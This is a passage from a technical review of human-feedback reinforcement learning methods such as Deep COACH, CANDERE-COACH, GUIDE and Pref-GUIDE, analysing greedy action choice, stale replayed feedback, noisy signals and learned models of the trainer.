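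However, an agent that sampled its actions from probabilities of 36%, 33% and 31% would look as if it had learned nothing, because it would pass over its preferred action almost two times out of three. Deep COACH therefore always takes the most probable action. The two choices depend on each other, because the flat policy lets the agent change its preferred action quickly, and always taking the most probable action lets the trainer see which one it prefers.

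### Two tasks in Minecraft

The agent stood in a 10 × 10 room with a gold block in the centre and could move forward, rotate left or rotate right. In goal navigation, it started at a random place and had to reach the block within 200 steps. Arumugam and colleagues scored each episode with +200 for reaching the block and −1 for each step, but the agent never received this score. In perimeter patrol, it had to walk clockwise round the edge of the room for 500 steps. Two of the four co-authors acted as trainers. They ran five trials of the first task and three of the second with each agent, did a warm-up run before each reported run, and left several hours between trials.

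The Deep COACH paper compares Deep COACH with two other agents. One is COACH with a linear policy on top of the same frozen encoder. The other is Deep TAMER, which uses a credit window of 0.2 to 2 seconds and the same network as Deep COACH except for the last step.

| Agent | Goal navigation | Perimeter patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Deep COACH | Reached the block consistently after a few episodes | Steady clockwise rounds, with brief lapses through the middle late on |
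| Deep TAMER | Also reached it consistently, but needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour first changed | Slow rounds with frequent stops; in some trials it forgot and never recovered |
| Linear COACH | Finished some episodes and failed others completely | Kept its distance from the centre but never walked a regular circuit |

Arumugam and colleagues report that Deep COACH learned each behaviour in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. They say nobody had reported how many signals Deep TAMER needs, but Warnell and colleagues give about 1,000 for a 15-minute session of Bowling.

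Arumugam and colleagues say an ordinary reward cannot capture the patrol task, since an agent that earned points at each corner would stand in one corner and collect them. A reward for every degree of clockwise progress near the wall would avoid this problem and still depend only on the current step. The task suited a trainer because the behaviour needs no memory, as the view in front of the agent is probably enough for it to decide whether to walk on or turn.

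The linear agent sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and feedback could not get it unstuck. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that going straight from many inputs to few outputs caused this. The shrinking score is enough to explain it if the agent followed the ordinary policy gradient, and Najar and colleagues had predicted this shrinking for COACH's gradient. The 2017 robot avoided it by changing the preferences directly. The linear agent also kept Deep COACH's learning rate of 0.00025 but used plain gradient steps. Deep COACH used the RMSProp optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the same learning rate produced different step sizes in the two agents.

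The comparison with Deep TAMER has a similar problem. In Bowling, Deep TAMER learned from the store every ten steps, or about twice a second. Arumugam and colleagues kept the interval of ten. If that still meant ten steps, Deep TAMER got 50 of these updates in a 500-step patrol, while Deep COACH got 500. This alone could explain why Deep TAMER needed so many signals before its behavior changed. Its credit window also caused trouble, because steps lasted about a second and one signal often covered two actions. When these were a left and a right rotation, Deep TAMER gave both the same label, and Arumugam and colleagues saw it loop between them.

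Deep COACH differs from the linear agent in its layers, replay, entropy term and optimiser. Arumugam and colleagues did not remove these one at a time, so their experiments show that the combination works, at least when two of its designers train it, but not which parts it needs. They say they wanted to show what is possible and had not tested whether most users would succeed.

In their 2021 review, Poole and Lee criticized Deep COACH for having been tested in only a few environments and never compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, so nobody knew how much better it was, if at all. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) partly addressed the first criticism by testing Deep COACH on Cart Pole, a standard simulation in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, though mainly to see how incorrect feedback affects it.

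### What a shrinking number of signals proves

Arumugam and colleagues take the decline in signals during training as a sign that the feedback depended on the agent's policy. This is weak evidence, because a trainer with a fixed standard, who presses minus after every wrong action and does nothing otherwise, will also press less often as mistakes become rarer. Better evidence is that the trainers stopped praising the agent near the end of the patrol while it was still doing the right thing, but they had written the paper and knew about diminishing returns.

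The trainers mostly criticised at first because of how the algorithm chooses actions. A greedy agent repeats its top-ranked action until another ranks higher. Praise keeps that action on top, so the quickest way for a trainer to get a different one is to criticise each action in turn until the right one comes up.

### Zero advantage

This way of teaching does not fit the theory behind COACH. A greedy policy puts all its weight on one action, $a^*$, so that

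$$V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s, a^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A^\pi(s, a^*) = 0$$

MacGlashan and colleagues explained diminishing returns by the advantage fading as the agent improves. In a greedy agent, the advantage of the chosen action is zero from the start, because the agent never takes any other action. A trainer who sent the exact advantage would give zero feedback whether the action was good or terrible, and the agent would learn nothing.

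The trainers in Minecraft did press buttons, so they must have compared the agent with something other than its greedy policy. They may have compared it with the agent they wanted. Arumugam and colleagues describe the feedback in one passage as "a relative judgement of recent behavior in comparison to the trainer's desired policy", though elsewhere in the paper they interpret it as the advantage. Comparing the agent with a desired policy is close to what people did when they scolded the "alright" dog for doing what it had always done. The trainers may also have compared each action with what the agent was doing a minute earlier, which would have been different if training was going well.

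A third possibility saves more of the mathematics. The update in Deep COACH uses the scores of the flat policy inside the network, and relative to that policy the favourite action does have an advantage. If the three actions are worth 0, 1 and 3 and their probabilities are 36%, 33% and 31%, the state is worth 1.26 and the favourite has an advantage of −1.26. A trainer who sent that number would be giving the right signal for the update. But the trainer would have to know the network's probabilities, and the greedy choice hides them. MacGlashan and colleagues assumed that trainers estimate the policy by watching the agent. Anyone who estimates it that way here will conclude that the agent takes the first action every time. (The action values would also have to assume that the agent acts at random later on, which it does not.)

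Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires random actions, but they argue that randomness makes the agent too hard for a trainer to read, and that the update still "captures the spirit" of how the policy should change when actions are chosen greedily. They also say, mistakenly, that greedy choice is consistent with the 2017 algorithm. In Real-time COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues have the agent draw each action from its policy, and they used a random softmax policy in their simulations. TAMER and Deep TAMER are the algorithms that always take the action that looks best. Random choice may have been less of a problem on the TurtleBot, where 30 decisions a second blur into one movement. In Minecraft, every stray rotation lasts about a second, long enough for the trainer to see it.

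Choosing actions greedily also makes the importance ratio wrong. The agent records that it took its most probable action with a probability of, say, 36%, when it was in fact certain to take it. In a policy this flat, the error mostly makes the updates about three times too large, which is tolerable. The missing actions are a worse problem, because reweighting can compensate for actions the old policy took rarely but not for those it never took. In any given state, the agent gets feedback on a second action only after the first is no longer the most probable.

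### Old judgements of a newer agent

Even if the agent chose its actions at random and recorded the right probabilities, the stored feedback would still be a judgement of an earlier version of the agent. The importance ratio changes how much each old signal counts, but not the signal itself.

Replaying old signals can be harmless if they are exact advantages. The robot in the earlier example can turn away, wait or drive forward, for values of 0, 1 and 3. Early in training, waiting had an advantage of +0.6, and later, when the robot mostly drove forward, −1.75. If the robot then replays the early signals with the ratio, its preference for waiting changes by −0.0875 on average before the learning rate, the same as with fresh signals. This is because the early signals differ from the late ones by the same amount for every action, and the update removes that constant difference. In a longer task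 the values of the actions would also have changed, and those differences would not cancel.

Deep COACH's feedback is only +1 or −1, which does not preserve the offset. The trainer sends +1 for waiting early on, and −1 later. For the later robot, fresh signs change the preference for waiting by −0.09 on average. Replayed early signs change it by +0.005, so they slightly favour waiting instead of helping to teach the robot that driving forward is better.

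The mathematics of the replay shows what becomes of such signals over time. The ratio times the score is $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) / p$, because the gradient of a logarithm divides by $\pi$ and the ratio multiplies by it. If a state has separate preferences and each of its $n$ stored windows has one entry, the agent is therefore climbing a fixed hill:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \frac{F_i}{p_i}\, \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s) + \beta H(\pi_\theta)$$

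$F_i$ is the signal that closed window $i$. The top of the hill is a softmax policy,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{g(a)/\beta}, \qquad g(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} \frac{F_i}{p_i}$$

If all the stored signals are praise for one of three actions, and the agent recorded a probability of one third for each action, then $g$ is 3 for the praised action and 0 for the others. At $\beta = 1.5$, the entropy term keeps the praised action's probability from rising above 79%, which leaves the policy open to correction. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability would be almost exactly 100%.

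The formula uses the stored signals and their recorded probabilities, but not the agent's current policy. The replay therefore treats feedback as a fixed property of the state and action, an assumption COACH was designed to avoid. If a trainer praises a clumsy turn ten times and later, once the agent can do better, scolds it ten times, all twenty signals are averaged together.

The ratio even gives the outdated praise more weight than the first scoldings. If the turn had a probability of 35% when the trainer praised it and 50% when the scolding began, each praise counts $1/0.35 = 2.9$ and each scolding at first counts $1/0.5 = 2$. The trainer then needs between 10 and 15 scoldings to cancel the ten praises, depending on how fast the probability falls.

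Arumugam and colleagues put no limit on the size of the replay buffer and drew windows from it evenly, so older signals were used more often. If 100 signals arrived at regular intervals over 500 steps, the agent would draw the first one over 400 times and the last one about once. The real sessions had more signals near the start, which would narrow the difference without removing it. This imbalance may have caused the lapses late in the patrol. Arumugam and colleagues blame a few updates from the replay memory for sending the agent through the middle of the room, and by then most of that memory had been recorded before the agent could patrol. A buffer that dropped its oldest windows would be easy to test.

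## What happens when the feedback is wrong or the trainer stops?

Stored feedback can mislead a COACH agent if the trainer's standard has changed since giving it. Other feedback is wrong from the start because the trainer pressed the wrong button or misjudged the action. If these mistakes are random, the average update is still in the right direction, but learning can become so slow that the trainer gives up before the agent learns the task.

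### The cost of random errors

Suppose that the trainer means to send $f$, which is either +1 or −1, and that each signal has a probability $p$ of coming out with the opposite sign. The average signal is then

$$(1-p)f + p(-f) = (1-2p)f$$

If each signal has the wrong sign with probability $p$, the average update is multiplied by $1-2p$, so it keeps its direction as long as $p$ is below one half. The noise doesn't shrink, because a wrong signal moves the policy as far as a right one. If the average effect of a single signal is already small compared with the noise, as it usually is when the trainer presses the button late, the agent needs about $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many signals as it would without the errors.

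| Share of wrong signals | Average signal | Signals needed, compared with no errors | What 100 signals are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 64 correct ones |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 36 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 16 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 4 |

The invented robot from earlier, which chose evenly between two actions, needed about 25 presses, each half a second late, before its average progress was as large as the noise. If 30% of the presses were also wrong, it would need about 160. The Minecraft trainers sent fewer than 100 signals in a whole session.

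Real mistakes are probably lopsided, since a soft-hearted trainer will praise bad actions more often than scold good ones. If the trainer turns intended praise into criticism with probability $q$ and intended criticism into praise with probability $r$, the average signal is

$$(1-q-r)f + (r-q)$$

The second term is the same for every action, so it drops out of the average policy-gradient update. A trainer who praises 40% of the bad actions and never scolds a good one therefore weakens that update as much as a trainer who makes 20% errors in both directions. The direct rule on the TurtleBot would not remove the second term. Mistakes that are more common for some actions than for others bias the update, and a large enough bias teaches the agent the wrong action.

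When the error rates are known, the average feedback is easy to correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) does this for ordinary rewards by replacing each observed reward with one that has the right average. If the signals are +1 and −1 and 30% are wrong, the replacements are +2.5 and −2.5. In COACH this is the same as raising the learning rate, which also amplifies the noise, so the agent needs as many signals as before. To learn from fewer signals, it has to work out which ones are wrong.

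### Filtering out wrong signals

*CANDERE-COACH* adds such a filter to Deep COACH. The filter is a small neural network, called a classifier, that learns to predict from the state and action whether the feedback will be +1 or −1. Before the session, it learns from a small set of examples whose labels are known to be correct. After that, each time the agent draws a batch of stored signals, the algorithm does the following:

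1. It calculates how badly each signal disagrees with the classifier's prediction. If the classifier gives praise a 90% chance, a praise has a loss of 0.1 and a criticism has a loss of 2.3.
2. It keeps the signals with the smallest losses. If 30% of all signals are wrong, it keeps 70% of the batch.
3. It takes some of the signals with the largest losses and reverses their sign. With only two possible answers, the opposite of a wrong signal is the right one.
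4. It trains both the policy and the classifier on the signals it kept and the ones it reversed.

The developers tested this on three simulated tasks: Cart Pole; Door Key, where the agent finds a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal; and Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft. The feedback came from a program with an expert policy, not from people. The program sent +1 when the agent's action matched the expert's and −1 when it did not, and the developers reversed a fixed share of these signals at random. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the program gave feedback on every tenth step.

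With unlimited feedback, plain Deep COACH learned Cart Pole even when 40% of the signals were wrong, although slowly, as the arithmetic predicts. The developers then limited feedback to 1,000 signals in Cart Pole and 5,000 in Lunar Lander. They chose each limit so that Deep COACH could solve the task with perfect feedback but might fail with errors, so the tests show the filter where it can help most. In Cart Pole, 750 signals were too few even without errors. Under the limits, errors made Deep COACH perform much worse, and it sometimes lost skills it had already learned.

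Replay is a likely reason. At one signal every ten steps, the 1,000 signals run out after 10,000 steps, and after that the agent can only replay stored ones. Replaying signals doesn't average out their errors. If an agent has nine signals about the same action in the same situation, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 10% when 30% of signals are wrong, and about 27% when 40% are.

| Task | Wrong signals | Deep COACH | CANDERE-COACH |
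|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30% | Very unstable | Learned well |
| Cart Pole | 40% | Failed to learn | Learned, but unstably |
| Door Key | 30% | Worse than the filtered version | Better |
| Door Key | 40% | Score of about 0.2 | Best of the methods tested |
| Lunar Lander | 30% | Never reached 200, the score that counts as a success | Reached it |
| Lunar Lander | 40% | Lower still | Best, but ended below 200 |

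In Cart Pole, filtering signals without reversing any raised the share of correct ones from 70% to about 95%. This increased the average signal from 0.4 to 0.9 of its full size. Even though the agent discards 30% of its feedback, it gets about three and a half times as much information from the original set as it would without filtering.

The filter needs to know the error rate and have a set of correct examples, neither of which an agent trained by a person would normally have. The error rate decides how many signals the filter keeps. If it were set for 30% errors, it would discard the 30% of signals that the classifier found least likely, even if the trainer made no mistakes. The developers drew the correct examples from the expert policy, using between 20 and 40 in Cart Pole, 12 in Door Key and 150 in Lunar Lander. A careful person could label 30 actions before a session, but the Cart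 Pole examples came from evenly spread positions and speeds, which a person could not easily arrange on a robot. When the developers put errors into these examples too, the method still worked with 10% or 20% errors and began to get worse at 30%.

### One correct label for each action

One of the four assumptions stated in *CANDERE-COACH*, that every action in every state has a single correct label, conflicts with the idea behind COACH. The paper's scripted trainer fits this assumption exactly, because it compares each action with an expert that never changes. But a COACH trainer praises the clumsy turn early in a session and scolds it later, and each label is correct when it is given.

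Suppose such a trainer has praised the turn often enough for the classifier to give praise a 90% chance. The first scolding will have one of the largest losses in the batch. The algorithm will either discard it or change it to praise, which encourages the robot's old habit just when the trainer is trying to break it. The classifier will adapt slowly because it trains on the filtered batch, which has few scoldings left. The classifier can learn the trainer's new standard only if the scoldings outnumber the signals that the filter removes.

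An experiment with people would show how often this happens. The developers left that for future work, along with the study of errors that are lopsided or depend on the situation. Two of them and a new co-author have since studied situation-dependent errors in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), but for a method in which the trainer compares two pieces of behaviour.

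*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) warns that methods tested only with simulated feedback may fail when people give inconsistent feedback. In its study, eight people rated recorded clips of an agent, and agents trained on these ratings did nearly as well as agents trained on simulated ones. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary human error. But the clips were a fixed set, so the study could not show whether people's standards shift as an agent improves.

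### After the trainer leaves

COACH has no model of the trainer. As *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) points out, it uses each feedback signal directly in the policy gradient instead of learning an estimate of the advantage from it. Basic COACH therefore stops learning when the trainer leaves. This is fine if the robot already does what the trainer wanted, but if it has learned only half the task, more practice will not help because the agent cannot evaluate new actions. Deep COACH keeps replaying stored signals, but it gets no feedback on new actions.

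According to *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), most methods that combine deep learning with advice from a trainer apply the advice only to the current state and discard it after one use, though recent research tries to make it reusable.

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the trainer. They recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks and paid them $20 a session. Each person rated the agent's performance by moving a mouse pointer over a window instead of pressing buttons, so every step received a rating between −1 and 1. The researchers shifted the ratings back by two seconds in one game and one second in the other two to allow for reaction time.

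The three games were a version of Atari Bowling, a maze in which the agent had 15 seconds to find a hidden treasure, and a hide-and-seek game in which it chased a scripted opponent through a maze. The agent saw only images. Zhang and colleagues added each rating to the game's own reward and trained the agent on the sum with DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A second network learned to predict the rating from the state and the action. After ten minutes the person stopped, and this network supplied the ratings for the next ten minutes.

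In Bowling, all the methods scored about the same. In the two mazes, the agents that people had guided had success rates up to 30% higher than agents that learned from the game's reward alone, and reached the same level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 people, they also beat a version of Deep TAMER, by up to 40 points. The 15 people who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests trained better agents than the group as a whole. (Zhang and colleagues report this relationship as a correlation of 7.522, which must be a misprint, since no correlation exceeds 1.)

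Treating ratings as reward with a discount factor of 0.99 could lead an agent to go round in circles, as Knox and Stone's agents did. The mazes happen to prevent this. Every step loses the agent one point and a rating is at most +1, so no loop can have a positive total if the ratings enter the sum at face value. The agent can only get a positive total by reaching the goal, which is worth 10 points. In a game without a time penalty, the same method could teach an agent to keep moving around to collect praise.

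### A frozen judgement

The network that replaced the trainer treats the rating as depending only on the state and the action, as TAMER does. Zhang and colleagues write that human standards often change during training, but their network cannot represent that change.

Such a network could safely learn advantages measured against one fixed policy, just as Q-learning could on the 2017 grid. The trouble comes when it mixes judgements of several policies. Take the robot that could turn away, wait or drive forward, and suppose that it meets the ball 100 times under its early policy and another 100 times after it has learned to drive forward every time. A trainer who sends exact advantages gives this feedback:

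| | Waiting | Driving forward |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 meetings | 10 times, +0.6 each | 10 times, +2.6 each |
| Next 100 meetings | Never | 100 times, 0 each |
| Average | +0.6 | +0.24 |

A network that fits these averages will score waiting above driving forward. If the agent learns from the network after the trainer has left, it will go back to waiting, even though the trainer made no mistakes. Diminishing returns help a person and a COACH agent finish a session smoothly, but they also make the best action look mediocre in the recorded feedback.

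Zhang and colleagues' participants may not have behaved like this, because they were only told to assess how the agent was performing. Someone rating by holding a mouse over a window can easily keep rating good driving at 1. But the scattered ratings that Ji and Chen found came from the same recordings.

The network can go out of date even if the trainer's standard never changes, because the agent reaches situations in which nobody has rated it. In one of the CANDERE-COACH tests on Cart Pole, the classifier was trained on only its first few examples, and its predictions became less accurate as the agent explored. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *CueLearner* with a model of corrections such as "more to the left". Each correction moved the agent's actions further from the ones the trainer had seen, so the model became less reliable. They asked the trainer for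 new feedback on the corrected actions and trained the model again. This works, but the trainer has to keep giving feedback, which the model was partly meant to avoid.

### Turning ratings into comparisons

To handle the changing standard, Ji and Chen's Pref-GUIDE keeps the first stage of GUIDE but replaces the network with one that learns from comparisons between ratings given within five seconds of each other. In each pair, the moment with the higher rating counts as better. If the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie, so that a slight tremor of the mouse is not recorded as a preference.

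Ten minutes of feedback contain about 1,200 ratings, which make almost 10,800 different pairs. The new network learns a score $r$ for each moment so that the scores agree with the comparisons as well as possible, using the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

In the ball example, the early pairs rank driving forward above waiting and waiting above turning away. The late pairs are all ties. No pair compares an early rating for waiting with a late rating for driving forward, so the network learns the right order.

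Ji and Chen had the agents continue training without their human trainers for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze. With the 15 trainers who had the best cognitive scores, Pref-GUIDE did better than GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze. A single careless trainer can apparently spoil comparisons as well as ratings.

To fix this, Ji and Chen combined the 50 networks by voting. The label for each pair is the share of networks that rate the first moment higher, so a pair with 40 such votes gets 0.8. They then trained a final network on these labels. This version performed best in every comparison, with all 50 people or the top 15, and in the two mazes it beat a reward that experts had designed by hand. Training one network on everybody's comparisons together did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the mazes.

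Voting needs 50 trainers for one task, which suits a company preparing a product better than someone teaching a robot at home. It also removes differences between people that may be preferences, not errors. Two people might want the robot to keep different distances from the ball, but voting would produce one distance for both.

The five-second window handles changes in the trainer's standard over time, but a trainer who follows the advantage also has a different standard in each situation. In five seconds, an agent may leave a place where it already behaves well and enter one where it is still clumsy. A correct step in the first place has an advantage of about zero, while a passable step in the second may earn praise. Pref-GUIDE learns a higher score for the second step, which rewards the agent for going where it is clumsy. COACH with a short trace avoids this problem because it compares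 only the actions available within each state. Ji and Chen's comparisons would avoid it only if both steps started from the same state. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that, for longer clips too, the value of the starting state cancels when both clips start from it.

The comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the scores, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. As with E-COACH, that constant matters in a task that ends at a goal, because an agent that takes longer to reach the goal collects the constant more times.

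### Keeping track of the policy behind the feedback

Neither GUIDE nor Pref-GUIDE was compared with COACH, so their results do not show whether reading the ratings as advantages would have worked better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) came closer to testing this by comparing two accounts of how people choose between recorded clips of behaviour. People prefer either the clip with more reward or the clip with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. Reward functions learned from real people's choices were better under the regret account.

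Regret is an advantage with its sign reversed, but it compares an action with what an optimal agent would do, whereas COACH compares it with what the current agent would do. The optimal policy does not change during training, so feedback based on regret would not go out of date. The regret account also fits the people in the virtual dog experiment who scolded the dog for taking its usual route, but it demands a lot of the trainer. *SP3O* (2026) objects that it assumes people know the advantage or can estimate it, and proposes a model that requires less of them.

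The judgement may also depend on which policy produced the clip. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that treating every clip as coming from an optimal agent leads to conflicting evidence, and it labels each clip with the policy behind it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to DPO, a widely used method for training language models on people's preferences. DPO in effect assumes that the model being trained produced the answers people compared, which is false when the answers came from several older models. A COACH agent could use such labels too. Deep COACH already stores the probability of each action along with the feedback. If it also stored a copy of the policy from that time, it could tell which policy an old signal was judged against, but it would still need some estimate of values to convert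 the signal into one relative to the current policy.

In recent robot systems, a program usually does that conversion. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a person takes over when the robot goes wrong, and a learned critic compares the person's action with one newly drawn from the robot's current policy, since the robot may no longer choose the action that the person overruled. The robot follows the person's example less closely as its own actions become nearly as good. *π*0.6* (2025) also calculates advantages from a learned value function, and its human helpers only label whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes step in to correct the robot. Both systems bring back the critic that COACH had replaced with a person. This lets them recalculate an old action's advantage whenever the policy changes and keep learning after the person has left.

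*ARM* (2026) asks people for what it calls advantage. Annotators compare two moments in a recording of a robot and mark whether the robot has made progress (+1), gone backwards (−1) or stood still (0), and a trained model then labels many more recordings. These labels can be reused safely because they measure progress towards the goal and don't depend on what the robot usually does. For the same reason, they can't show whether COACH's reading of feedback is right.

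Live teaching does seem to keep people watching for changes in the learner. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, analysed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them the robots followed scripts and learned nothing, yet the teachers changed their demonstrations and timing in response to what looked like learning. This supports MacGlashan and colleagues' view that trainers base their feedback on the policy they infer. It also means that a trainer's standard can rise when the policy has not changed, for instance if a COACH agent happens to do well a few times in a row.

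Researchers could use the GUIDE recordings to test directly whether people's ratings follow the advantage more closely than they follow the regret or a fixed score for the state and action. Zhang and colleagues saved copies of the agent every minute or two while people rated it, so researchers could estimate each action's advantage under the policy the agent had at that time.
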